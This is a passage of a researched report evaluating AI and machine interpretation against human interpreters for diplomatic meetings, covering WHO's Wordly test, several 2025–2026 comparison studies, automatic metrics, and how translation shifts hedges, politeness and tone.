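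The criterion relies on the grader's judgement of what would embarrass a government, and it gets harder to meet the longer someone speaks. If an interpreter makes one such error an hour on average, at random moments, the chance of getting through a three-minute speech without one is about 95%, but for an hour-long meeting it is only about 37%. The criterion is fair enough for comparing short speeches of similar length, but an organisation would have to turn it into a rate, such as errors per hour, before using it to approve a system for a day of negotiations.

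### The results

The scores ranged from 5% to 83%, with a mean of 46%. The lowest was for the interpretation of a speech by the Democratic Republic of the Congo from French into Arabic, in which the graders counted nine reputational risks. The interpretation of Australia's speech from English into French scored highest and was the only one above the pass mark, but it contained one reputational risk, so none passed under the strict rule.

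The graders counted 228 reputational risks in the 90 interpretations, which covered a little over four hours of speech. That is nearly one risk a minute. The high pass mark affected the result, but not much. Six interpretations would have passed at a mark of 70%, and 22 at 60%.

| Language | Mean score for speeches in this language | Mean score for interpretations into it | Reputational risks in interpretations into it |
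|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49% | 42% | 41 |
| Chinese | 45% | 40% | 35 |
| English | 54% | 51% | 46 |
| French | 36% | 50% | 40 |
| Russian | 41% | 45% | 32 |
| Spanish | 48% | 45% | 34 |

Interpretations into English had the best scores and the most reputational risks. WHO noted this but did not explain it. One possible reason is that embarrassing mistakes are easier to recognise in an interpretation that otherwise makes sense.

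The ranking of source languages is weak evidence, because scores differed more between speeches in the same language than between languages. The French speeches by Haiti and Senegal averaged 60% and 25%. The Russian speeches by Russia and Uzbekistan averaged 52% and 17%, although their speeds were almost the same. The team had noted a strong accent in Uzbekistan's speech and none in Russia's. Speed by itself seems to have mattered less, since Spain's speech, the fastest at 185 words a minute, averaged 65%.

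The software also lagged much further behind the speaker than human interpreters do, with delays that sometimes exceeded 32 seconds. As a result, the interpretation sometimes omitted the last sentences of a speech. In a negotiation, a half-minute delay would also leave one side still listening to an offer while the other was already discussing it.

The software also struggled to detect which language was being spoken. The multilingual series averaged 40%, against 48% for the speeches whose language the team had set. When the speaker changed, the software took a sentence or two to switch languages. It also rendered the English-speaking chair's words from English into English, often inaccurately.

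### Which step caused which error

Comparing the five target languages can help show where an error began. An error that appears in all five probably comes from speech recognition, because the translations all start from the same transcript. If it appears in only one or two, the likely cause is translation or the synthetic voice. The table sorts the main examples using this comparison and the team's own view of the cause.

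| Step | What the speaker said | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "Greece" and "Haiti" | "Chris" and "Heidy", in all languages |
| Speech recognition, probably | "Stratified health", in Chinese | "Airplane health", in all languages |
| Text translation | Maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%" | "To about 70%", in French and Russian |
| Text translation | "Joy Bangla", the national slogan of Bangladesh | The name of the chair, as a woman |
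| Speech synthesis | Various words in Arabic and Russian output | Wrong vowels or stress, which in Arabic changed some meanings |
| Recognition and synthesis | Large numbers and dates | Wrong or incomprehensible figures |

The "airplane" error looks like a mishearing because the Chinese words for "tiered" (*fēnjí*) and "aeroplane" (*fēijī*) sound alike. A human interpreter who misheard the word would probably have realised that the speaker was not talking about the health of aeroplanes. Human interpreters can also work around an unfamiliar name, for example by using the person's title instead, but the software did not use such methods.

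Anyone in the room would have noticed "Chris" and "Heidy", but the change from "by about 70%" to "to about 70%" is harder to spot, like "can" for "can't" in the earlier example. If 100 women in a group used to die, a fall by 70% leaves 30 deaths, while a fall to 70% leaves 70. Only a delegate who understood both languages, or who already knew the country's figures, could have caught the error.

The most alarming error came in Spain's statement, which referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas. The Arabic audio said "Ifer", which means nothing, while the AI transcript replaced Hamas with the United States. A delegate listening to the audio would have been puzzled, but one reading the transcript might have concluded that Spain had accused the United States of terrorism. The American Translators Association's *Think AI Should Replace Interpreters?* says the software confused Hamas with the US, which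 is true of the transcript but not of the Arabic audio.

The voice and the transcript also differed in other speeches, so the team had to correct transcripts against the audio before grading. Anyone who investigates an error at a real meeting needs a recording of the interpretation, since the transcript may not show what delegates heard. WHO recommended that its staff record meetings that use AI interpretation, send the recordings to the interpretation team, and have people present who understand the languages.

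The team concluded that AI interpretation was still experimental and unfit for WHO meetings with outside participants. WHO's current rule allows supervised use of tools that its language staff have approved.

### Objections to the test

WHO interpreters and translators did the grading, with help from two people who teach or have taught interpreting at the University of Geneva. Most of them do work that AI interpretation could replace, and the team had a poor opinion of the technology before the study began. Claudio Fantinuoli, who studies machine interpreting, writes in *Interpreting without intelligence* (2025) that this kind of scepticism has valid grounds, although it would be easy to dismiss as the common belief that one's own field is immune to automation.

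The graders may have been strict. If the 228 reputational risks had been scattered at random over the 90 interpretations, about seven interpretations would have had none, but every interpretation had at least one, and 29 had exactly one. The team had asked graders to identify risks in each interpretation, so some may have felt that they ought to find one. Alternatively, nearly every speech may have contained something difficult to interpret, such as the name of a country. WHO does not report having two people grade the same interpretation separately, which would have shown how much the marks depended on the grader. But the worst errors, such as giving a country's name as "Heidy", are not a matter of opinion.

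Other judges of AI interpretation also have a stake in the result. Tarre (2026), in *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans*, reports on a survey published by Wordly. It covered 205 people responsible for multilingual meetings at large American and British organisations, and 66% said AI gave better quality than human interpreters. Organisers save money by using AI, and many cannot check an interpretation into a language they do not speak. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, warn that users may not detect errors and may judge an interpretation by how fluent it sounds. Judges who can hear the errors are more useful than those who can't, even if they have a stake in the result.

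Wordly advertises accuracy "as high as 98-99%" and quality that matches or exceeds that of human interpreters at corporate meetings and conferences. It does not explain what the percentage measures. If it is the share of correct words, scores for whole segments could be much lower. With 98% of words correct and errors spread at random, nearly half of all 30-word segments would contain at least one wrong word. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a single-word error did change "Haiti" to "Heidy".

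A more serious gap is that the team did not grade any human interpretation on the same scale. Nobody knows whether a good interpreter would have scored 95% or 75% on these speeches, or how many reputational risks the graders would have found. Petrocheilou (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Interpreting*, notes in her summary of the test that people are also known to have trouble with names and figures. The 46% therefore shows that Wordly did badly by the team's standard, but not how much worse it was than a person. The comparison would have been easy to make, since the Assembly has its own interpreters and the speeches were public. Later tests, covered in the next section, graded people and machines on the same scale.

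The team chose hard speeches instead of drawing them at random. This probably lowered the scores, and it means the mean does not estimate how Wordly would have done across the whole Assembly. However, accents, figures and names are normal in such meetings, and a system that fails on them is not much use there. The test was easier than a negotiation in one respect, because each delegate read or gave a short statement without being questioned. Bargaining involves interruptions, half-finished sentences and answers that make sense only if the listener remembers the question.

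The team also tested only one product, so its results cannot be generalised to every system. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems, not including Wordly, on the same prepared speech and found that the weakest made more than four times as many weighted errors as the best. Other tests give some support to the WHO result. WHO reports that another international organisation tested KUDO and reached very similar conclusions. The *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025) describes informal trials of Wordly and Interprefy that ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ran from 2023 onwards. Delegates found the quality acceptable for general information in most languages except Arabic, but ITU considered it insufficient for negotiations. None of the vendors that ITU contacted could supply an objective evaluation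 of its own system.

Wordly might also have done better with preparation. The company told the team that the tool could not be trained, but it now invites customers to upload glossaries of thousands of terms, including speakers' names. A list of member states and ministers might have prevented "Chris" and "Heidy", but it would not have prevented "by about 70%". Similarly, one entry for the Senkaku Islands would have prevented NHK's error.

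Systems have improved since the test, so its scores are now a poor guide to what the best ones can do. Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, who ran an experiment in Warsaw in June 2025, argue in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (2026) that any such comparison must be dated, because performance can change within months. By February 2026, according to Ding, the best system did about as well as the stronger human interpreters on a prepared speech in English. Speech recognition was still the main weakness on that speech and caused between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors, so the kinds of mistake the WHO team found have persisted even though its scores are out of date. The team called its study a baseline for later comparisons. The 18 speeches are still public, so anyone could run them through a current system and grade the Assembly's human interpreters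 alongside it.

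## Machine and human interpreters compared, 2025–2026

In February 2026, the best of five commercial AI interpretation systems conveyed a prepared speech more accurately than most of the 26 people who interpreted the same recording. On an unscripted interview, which is closer to how negotiators talk, even the best system did worse than most of them. WHO's test could not make this comparison because its graders did not assess any human interpreters. Four studies published in 2026 compare people and machines on the same speeches and also show what professional interpreters get wrong.

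### Prepared speeches and unscripted talk

Ding ran the February 2026 comparison with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all native speakers of Chinese. They interpreted two English recordings into Chinese: a speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, who was British prime minister at the time, and an interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived. Five publicly available systems, including those built into Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, received the same audio.

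Ding and a second experienced interpreter split each recording into two parts of about 25 segments and marked the errors. A major error distorts or omits the main message of a segment, while a minor error only makes it less precise. The score is the number of major errors plus a fifth of the number of minor ones, so lower is better. In the second part of Sunak's speech, for example, the best system made five major errors and ten minor ones, which gives 5 + 10/5 = 7. With this score, one major error outweighs several minor ones, whereas WHO's average gave every segment the same weight.

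| Recording | Best system's score | People it beat, out of 26 | Weakest system's score | People it beat, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 | 29.8 | 0 |
| Sunak's speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 | 20.8 | 0 |
| Interview, part 2 | 14.4 | 10 | 23.4 | 0 |

The raters also judged how natural and correct the Chinese was. The best system scored higher than 11 of the 26 people on each part of the speech and none of them on the interview.

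The systems had particular trouble with conversation. When one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all", the system that had done best on Sunak's speech ran the two remarks together and produced Chinese that thanked the host for *not* having the guest attend in person. None of the five systems showed where one speaker stopped and the next began. In a negotiation, the same fault could attach one side's "no" to the other side's offer. Four of the five also took "march" in "that march has just been constant", a remark about steady progress, to mean the month, a mistake none of the human interpreters made. Speech recognition had caused most of the major errors on Sunak's speech, but it caused only 18% of the best system's major errors in the first part of the interview, so better recognition would have prevented few of them.

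Korybski and colleagues found the same weakness in a live experiment in Warsaw in June 2025. A lecturer spoke in English for 40 minutes and then took questions in Polish. Two interpreters accredited by the EU institutions, two final-year students and two commercial systems interpreted at the same time. The companies helped set up their systems and stood by during the talk. In three samples totalling about 2,070 words, the accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27 and the two systems 53 and 51.

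At one point the lecturer began a quotation with "America is...", said "sorry", and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean". The accredited interpreters gave only the corrected quotation. One system produced a single Polish word meaning "one". The other produced Polish for "America is sorry", followed by a request to go round the Pacific. Most listeners would have blamed the software for such an odd passage, but a foreign delegation that heard only the first half might have taken it as an apology.

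Both studies have limits. Ding used one speech and one interview, so the difference in results between the two may be partly due to the speakers or the interview's faster pace. Both speakers had standard native accents and used little technical vocabulary, which favours machines. Ding was also one of the two raters. The raters scored the interpreters mainly from recordings without names, and the systems from transcripts mixed with a few of the interpreters' own. They may still have recognised a colleague's voice or guessed which transcripts came from software. In the Warsaw study, the evaluators marked each interpreter's or system's output in a separate file, so they probably knew whose work they were reading. They also gave every error equal weight.

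### What people leave out and what machines change

On the second part of Sunak's speech, the eight strongest interpreters averaged 6.0, close to the best system's 7.0, but the interpreters and the system made different kinds of errors.

| Type of error | Best system | Eight strongest interpreters, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors of meaning | 4 | 1.2 |
| Major omissions | 1 | 1.5 |
| Minor shifts of meaning | 9 | 2.4 |
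| Minor omissions | 0 | 5.9 |
| Items left out of a list | 0 | 4.5 |

When Sunak listed the growth, the jobs and the change that AI would bring, interpreters often dropped one of the three, while the strongest systems usually kept them all. Good interpreters drop details on purpose to protect the main point. Weaker ones lose main points too, and the eight weakest of the 26 interpreters left out an average of nine main messages in the same passage, about a third of the total.

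Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, found the same division in speeches to the European Parliament. Ioannidis compared the Parliament's official Greek interpreting of three English speeches from November 2025 with a machine version. The speeches, on Hungary, migrant smuggling and relations with Mediterranean countries, lasted about 17 minutes in all and were divided into 57 propositions, or pieces of meaning that can be judged separately. The official interpreting contained 49 errors, 31 of them omissions. The machine version contained 28 errors and no omissions. Major errors were about equally common, with four in the interpreting and three in the machine version.

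The machine had a much easier task than the interpreters in this test, where it appeared to do better. Ioannidis gave automatic transcripts of the speeches to DeepL, a text translation program, so it did not have to keep up with a speaker. The result shows what a cascade might achieve if time did not matter.

The machine's mistakes could also cause trouble between institutions. A recognition error turned the Court of Justice of the European Union into the "General Audit Office". The machine also rendered "rule of law" as "good governance", a much vaguer standard in a debate about whether Hungary was breaking EU values. The human interpreter shortened "High Representative", the title of the EU's foreign policy chief, to "representative", and changed an "economic" footprint into an "environmental" one.

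Ioannidis was the only annotator and treated the interpreter's adaptations for the audience as good practice, which helps to explain why the human version has no errors of tone. One adaptation is debatable. The speaker thanked the Commissioner for being there, but the interpreter thanked the Commission for being there "at least", which sharpened an implied complaint about the Council. Listeners in the chamber may have found this helpful, but a negotiator might object to an interpreter sharpening a criticism.

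Ding argues that distortions are riskier than omissions because a distortion gives the listener wrong information without warning, while an omission leaves the listener with less information. Nobody tested this on listeners, and the risk of an omission depends on what is left out. If an interpreter drops "subject to approval by parliament", the other side hears a firmer promise than the speaker made. Professional interpreters also distort, as Korchilov did with "verifying".

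Measured error rates for human interpreters vary. The Parliament's interpreter made 22.8 errors per 1,000 words by Ioannidis's count, while the accredited interpreters in Warsaw made about 5. All of them were professionals who met the standard that EU institutions require, so much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of the speeches and from what each researcher counted as an error. An error rate is hard to interpret unless a machine or another interpreter was measured in the same way.

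### What listeners understood

Matsushita (2026), in *Understanding AI interpreting in context*, tested how much an audience takes in, which error counts do not show. The participants were 56 current and former journalists in Japan, whom a research firm divided into two groups of 28 with a similar mix of age, gender and experience. Both groups watched Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, open an online press conference for Japanese reporters. One group heard one of Japan's top interpreters, and the other heard KUDO's commercial AI service as it was in February 2025. The speech lasted just under 12 minutes, at a pace WHO would consider ideal for interpreting.

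The journalists could watch only once before answering ten questions. Those who heard the human interpreter averaged 4.50, and those who heard the AI averaged 3.71. The interpreter group did better on seven questions according to the published item scores, but eight according to the article's text. The gap was widest on a question about what the G7 countries had promised, which 68% of the interpreter group and 29% of the AI group answered correctly.

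The journalists could answer "I don't know" to every question, to discourage guessing. The AI group chose this 17.9% of the time and the human group 12.5%. When asked what Japanese business leaders had told Stiell, 64% of the AI group said they did not know, compared with 46% of the human group.

Listeners described the AI's delivery as flat and mechanical, and Matsushita concludes that this made it harder to tell the main points from the details. That is plausible, but the two versions also used different words, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the translation. Having a person read the AI's text aloud would have separated them.

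The AI group did better on two questions, possibly because the human interpreter avoided literal translation. Stiell used the phrase "clean energy boom" four times. The AI repeated it literally, while the interpreter chose more polished Japanese each time. When the test asked about economic effects, 64% of the AI group picked the growth of the clean energy industry, against 25% of the human group. Varying a key term can make listeners less likely to notice it, and in a negotiation it could also suggest that the speaker meant something new.

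Matsushita ran no significance tests, arguing that the nature and direction of the effect mattered more. A rough calculation from the published totals shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of such experiments if a journalist's answers to the ten questions were unrelated. The true figure is higher, because good listeners tend to do well on several questions at once. The result is suggestive, but it concerns one interpreter and one speech. No group heard the original English, so it is unclear how many wrong answers were due to interpreting and how many to hard questions.

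In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) uses the term "accuracy illusion" to describe how some systems come close to human interpreters in the accuracy of their text but fail to support a smooth conversation.

### Claims of parity and the scores behind them

Developers have claimed several times that their systems match human translators and interpreters. As Downie and Moorkens recount, Microsoft researchers made this claim in 2018 about translating Chinese news into English, although the professional translations in their own experiment had significantly fewer errors. In 2024, ByteDance researchers reported that their system matched human interpreters between English and Chinese on largely unprepared speech. They took their human benchmark from earlier publications, as Ding points out, and no interpreter worked on the same speeches.

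Much of the evidence for machine interpreting comes from automatic scores, which can mislead when leaving words out is good practice. BLEU, one such score, counts the sequences of up to four words that an output shares with a reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "My delegation would like to thank our hosts for their warm welcome, and we ask for two more weeks to study the text," an interpreter who said "We thank our hosts and ask for two more weeks to study the text" would lose points for brevity despite conveying the main points.

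- An interpreter says, "We thank our hosts and ask for two more weeks to study the text." The request is intact, and the BLEU score is about 38 out of 100.
- A machine gives the reference word for word, except that it says "months" in place of "weeks". The request is wrong, and the score is about 88.

Newer programs such as COMET learn from human ratings of translations and cope better with paraphrase. The main measure in the 2026 speech translation contest IWSLT was a COMET score, according to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026). But the ratings COMET learns from mostly concern written translation, and interpreters change much more than translators do. According to *Exploring the Correlation between Human and Machine Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2024), interpreters restructure what they hear and deliberately omit parts of it.

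*EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared professional interpreters' scores for six commercial systems with scores from the automatic metrics COMET and BLEU. From English into Chinese, COMET agreed with the interpreters about which system was better in nine of the 15 possible pairs, where chance would give seven or eight. BLEU agreed in 12. In one example, the interpreters rated a version higher because it shortened a repeated warning without losing its message, but a wordier version scored higher on COMET.

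Yan and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, built their own evaluator from a large language model and instructions developed with interpreters. It agreed with the interpreters on all 15 pairs from English into Chinese, but on only 11 from Chinese into English. They had no separate set of recordings to test it on, so its results on new material may be worse. In another attempt, *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment* (2025) combined measures of the sound and the text, which together accounted for about 47% of the variation in human scores.

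Automatic scores are still useful to developers for checking whether a new version of a system is better than the last. They are a poor basis for approving a system for use in a negotiation, because none of them measures the consequences of a mistake for the people in the room.

### The newest live models, by language

Systems that translate while someone is speaking have multiplied in 2026, and most published tests of them use only automatic scores. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) gives results for ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 in seven language directions, measured with a version of COMET on a 0-to-100 scale.

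| Direction | Quality score | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| German into English | 88.6 | 5.9 |
| Spanish into English | 88.6 | 5.6 |
| Portuguese into English | 86.9 | 5.5 |
| French into English | 86.7 | 5.9 |
| English into German | 85.4 | 7.9 |
| English into Chinese | 72.8 | 5.3 |
| English into Japanese | 45.5 | 9.4 |

Some of the gap is probably real, because Japanese usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so a system has to wait or guess. But the scoring program may account for part of the gap. When Yan and colleagues tested four other commercial systems on talks from the same collection, with a different version of COMET, the order of the two languages reversed. The best result was 0.88 into Japanese and 0.79 into German, on a scale of 0 to 1. Scores like these therefore do not show which languages are safe for AI interpretation.

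Human ratings are better evidence, but rarer. Yan and colleagues' interpreters gave one system an average of 83 out of 100 on one set of English recordings and 62 on another, so even within a single language pair, a good score on one kind of speech is a poor guide to the score on another. In *NaijaS2ST*, which covers Nigerian languages, bilingual raters gave systems built on audio language models more than 88 out of 100 on average, and cascades between 65 and 77. Igbo received the lowest scores. The raters judged single utterances, which are easier to translate than a continuous speech.

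The latest test, *Babelfish* (2026), dates from the end of October and compares a new system with four commercial services, including OpenAI's and Google's live translation models, for interpreting between English and Chinese. On one set of recordings, OpenAI's service returned valid results for only part of the material, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from those of the other systems. They also attributed half a second of the service's delay to an overloaded server. They were working from mainland China through proxies, which may have contributed. If a service stopped responding during a summit, one delegation would lose its interpretation, however accurate the service was otherwise.

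### How large the gap is

When a native speaker reads a prepared English text to a Chinese audience, the best system now matches good professionals on meaning, although its Chinese is less natural. On the unscripted interview, the best system's weighted errors were 1.6 to 1.8 times the professionals' average. In Warsaw in June 2025, the two systems made nearly five times as many errors as the accredited interpreters. That test used other products and a simpler error count, so the two ratios cannot be compared to measure progress over time.

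None of the four studies includes the live translation models that OpenAI and Google offered by the autumn of 2026, and the gap has probably narrowed since those studies. None covers Arabic or Russian either, and WHO's test is still the best evidence on diplomatic speech in those languages.

Machines handle prepared statements better than any other part of a negotiation, and these are also the easiest part to translate and check in writing beforehand. Bargaining is mostly unscripted. Of the 14 professionals in Ding's study, 13 said their usual work was either mostly unscripted or an even mix of scripted and unscripted speech.

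Human interpreters also need checking. A bilingual colleague should listen mainly for missing conditions and items dropped from lists when monitoring a person, and for fluent sentences with the wrong meaning when monitoring software. A delegate who hears only the interpretation will find either kind of mistake hard to notice.

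## Politeness, hedging and tone: two experiments of 2026

Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that machine translation conveys facts better than it conveys a speaker's intentions and manners, and that the usual automatic scores show little of this difference. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), from KAIST in South Korea, tested ten translation set-ups on dialogue. All ten scored lower on intent than on meaning, and lower again on social fit. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), from the University of Amsterdam, had AI players negotiate through machine translation in a board game. The translators sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these errors tended to have more failed moves. Both experiments used written text and simulated people, so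 they test only the translation step of a cascade.

### One offer in three renderings

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a commitment, such as "may" or "in principle". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises the linguist Bruce Fraser's account, in which hedges let speakers show how committed they are to a statement. Register is how formal and polite someone's wording is. A translator can change either one without changing any fact in the sentence.

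Suppose a minister tells a French-speaking delegation, "We would be prepared to consider inspections in March." The sentence has three hedges. "Would" makes the offer conditional, "be prepared to" expresses willingness without a promise, and "consider" commits the minister only to thinking about inspections. Here are three ways software might translate the sentence.

| French rendering | Back in English | What the other side may conclude |
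|---|---|---|
| *Nous serions disposés à envisager des inspections en mars.* | "We would be prepared to consider inspections in March." | Inspections are open for discussion |
| *Nous sommes prêts à accepter des inspections en mars.* | "We are ready to accept inspections in March." | The minister has agreed |
| *Nous pourrions éventuellement étudier la question des inspections en mars.* | "We could possibly look into the question of inspections in March." | The minister is politely refusing |

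All three renderings are correct, courteous French about inspections in March, so a delegate who hears only the French has no reason to doubt any of them. After the second, the minister will seem to break a promise by raising conditions the next day. After the third, the French-speaking side may withdraw a concession it had planned to offer in return. The Treaty of Wuchale led to a similar dispute, over whether a verb in Article 17 expressed an option or an obligation.

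Human translators change hedges too. According to *Translators' professional responsibilities and translation strategies*, the translation scholar Christina Schäffner concluded in 1998 that translators of political texts may keep a hedge, replace it with another type, delete it or add a new one.

Even a literal translation can change the strength of a commitment. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of an employee asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation by saying "It is possible". Translated word for word into English, the Japanese answer sounds like agreement.

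### How often machines change a hedge

Few researchers have measured this directly. Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Hedges in Bidirectional Translations of Publicity-Oriented Documents*, call research on the translation of hedges in political texts "extremely limited", and their study covers human translations. Ranuntu and Qarimah compared Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on a diplomatic text in *Can AI Speak Diplomacy?* and also note that such comparisons are rare.

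*Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) reports how 11 German-to-English systems handled modal verbs, such as "can", "could" and "must", with 180 test items for each verb form. On average, the systems got 87.4% right in the present tense, 71.6% on conditional forms like "would be able to" and 53.2% on forms like "could have". Translation has improved a great deal since 2020, so the percentages are out of date, but they still suggest that conditional forms, which negotiators use for tentative offers, are harder to translate than plain statements.

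The closest recent evidence comes from language models paraphrasing English texts in English. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from X-ray reports. In one case, the report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed from the original in certainty. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. Explicit instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

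The changes also accumulated in the medical texts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. At a summit, the same sentence may pass through a relay language, a summary and a set of minutes. Belem and colleagues did not test translation, so it is unclear whether hedges would weaken at the same rate. Their measure is also imprecise, because an AI judge decided which of two sentences sounded more certain, and human readers who made the same comparison agreed with one another only weakly.

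In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked people and models to comment on someone's performance. The models relied too much on hedging and indirectness, even where people would have been warm. The experiment did not involve translation, but a model that tones down its own opinions may also tone down a minister's, for example by translating "We cannot accept this" as "We have some concerns".

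Translation may also shift the emotional tone of a speech. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) compares Russian presidential speeches over five terms with their English translations. The Russian originals contained fewer emotive words than ordinary Russian, while both the human and the machine translations matched ordinary English. The machine translation also exaggerated changes in tone from one term to the next, especially from the third term onwards. A foreign ministry that read only the machine translation might therefore overestimate a change in mood.

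### The KAIST test of meaning, intent and social fit

Haznitrama and Oh's study, from September 2026, covers Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, with translation in all 12 directions between them. The ten set-ups included general language models, Google Translate and two other dedicated translation programs. Each of the 5,624 scenarios went through the same steps:

1. The researchers took a line from film or television subtitles and favoured lines with difficult features, such as honorifics, the words and endings that mark respect.
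2. An AI model described the setting and the speakers' relationship, then wrote a checklist of yes/no questions. On average there were about three on meaning, six on intent and seven on social fit.
3. One of the ten set-ups translated the line, and another model played the listener and replied.
4. An AI judge answered the questions, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

In one scenario, an Indonesian character gently tells Zhiya that they cannot change the past. Google Translate's Korean version was accurate, but it ended in a formal style better suited to a news bulletin. The line needed warmth, so the translation met 2 of the 23 requirements, a score of 0.09. This suggests that a single choice of style can make an accurate translation fail many requirements at once.

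The table shows how often the translations met each kind of requirement. The researchers grouped similar questions and averaged the results over the ten set-ups.

| Requirement | Into Korean | Into Indonesian | Into Bengali | Into Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| Intent | 66.8% | 75.1% | 71.7% | 56.8% |
| Social fit | 55.6% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 51.4% |

The decline was steepest in Korean, where verb endings show the speaker's relationship to the listener. Japanese has a similar system. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), programs that translate from English often produce Japanese that is too casual or misuses honorifics, because English grammar does not mark respect. The program has to guess the relationship, and in a first meeting between two delegations, a wrong guess could sound insulting or servile.

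The decline is probably real, but the table may exaggerate it. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations and were more generous than the AI judge. When the researchers applied the human ratings to the whole set, the scores rose by 12 to 19 percentage points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean and hardly changed in Arabic. The increases were larger for intent and social fit than for meaning, which would narrow the gap. The human ratings were also imperfect, because the raters saw only the translations and not the original lines.

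AI judges also have trouble with Korean honorifics. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, reports that the judges confused two neighbouring polite styles. The judges' agreement with human raters rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once the researchers added a simple check of verb endings. The KAIST judge had no such check, though it agreed with the Korean raters on 79% of the social-fit questions, slightly more often than on the questions about meaning.

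Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the results and was one of the ten systems tested. It scored highest, with 89.8%, against 44.1% for the small model Tiny Aya. Haznitrama and Oh compared its verdicts with those of two other judges and found no sign that it favoured its own translations. The comparison does not show whether Gemini benefited from answering questions it had written.

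The weighting would be wrong for diplomacy, because social fit accounts for 44% of the questions and meaning for about 18%. On a 16-question checklist, a translation that gave the wrong month but met every other requirement would score 15 out of 16, or 94%. WHO's average had the same weakness, which its rule on reputational risks was meant to offset.

The researchers also tested six-turn conversations. Two mid-sized language models met 92% to 94% of the requirements, while Tiny Aya and a dedicated translation program met 45% to 47%. Showing a model the earlier turns raised its score by at most about two points. These scores are not comparable with the single-line scores because the checklists for conversations were easier. In a small trial, the two kinds of checklist gave results more than 20 points apart for the same opening lines.

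### What a better brief changes

Human interpreters ask for documents before a meeting, and a language model can also receive a brief. Haznitrama and Oh gave seven models four different briefs for about 1,090 of the hardest scenarios.

| Brief | What it contained | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The two languages and an order to translate literally without adapting the tone | 36.4% |
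| Direct with context | The same, with a description of the conversation | 40.3% |
| Specification | Purpose, audience, register, terminology and cultural adjustments | 49.0% |
| Cultural | Encouragement to translate freely, with notes on the two cultures | 51.3% |

The rise from 36.4% to 51.3% overstates what a brief can do, because the first brief told the models to leave the tone alone and the checklist marked them on tone. A simple request to translate would have been a fairer baseline. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) used that baseline, comparing translations from English into more than 50 languages with and without a short instruction about audience and purpose. For a mid-sized model, the instruction raised the suitability score by 16.9 points out of 100 and the overall quality score by 5.7.

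Instructions helped most with conversation and social media and made almost no difference to news. Prepared statements at a summit are closer to news, so instructions would probably help less with them than with the informal exchanges around them.

The choice of model mattered even more. In the KAIST experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 40.3% with the direct brief to 75.2% with the cultural one, while Tiny Aya's rose by only about four points. Instructions could also make a small model worse. The smallest model that Merx and colleagues tested failed completely on 7% of the Javanese sentences without instructions and on 45.5% with them, usually because it answered in the wrong language. Anyone who writes a longer brief for a summit therefore has to retest the system with it.

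Asking a model for a polite translation can also lead it to add things the speaker did not say. Tenzer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails from English into Japanese with three prompts. In one e-mail, an employee asked a manager for two more days because a colleague's data was out of date. With a plain request, the model kept the first names and added a Japanese honorific. With detailed guidance on Japanese etiquette, it used the manager's job title and added an apology for "my failure to check properly". The employee had apologised for any inconvenience but had not admitted that mistake. The phrase is normal courtesy in a Japanese office, but in a dispute over a broken agreement it could be read as an admission of fault.

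The most successful KAIST brief would suit a negotiation badly because it encouraged the models to translate liberally and to spell out cultural information that the speaker had left implicit. Negotiators often leave things implicit on purpose. The specification brief is a better starting point. It required the models to keep names, numbers and terms exact and to stay close to the original in length and structure, and it produced most of the improvement. A diplomatic version would also need to forbid the models from adding, removing or strengthening any condition. None of these experiments tested such a brief.

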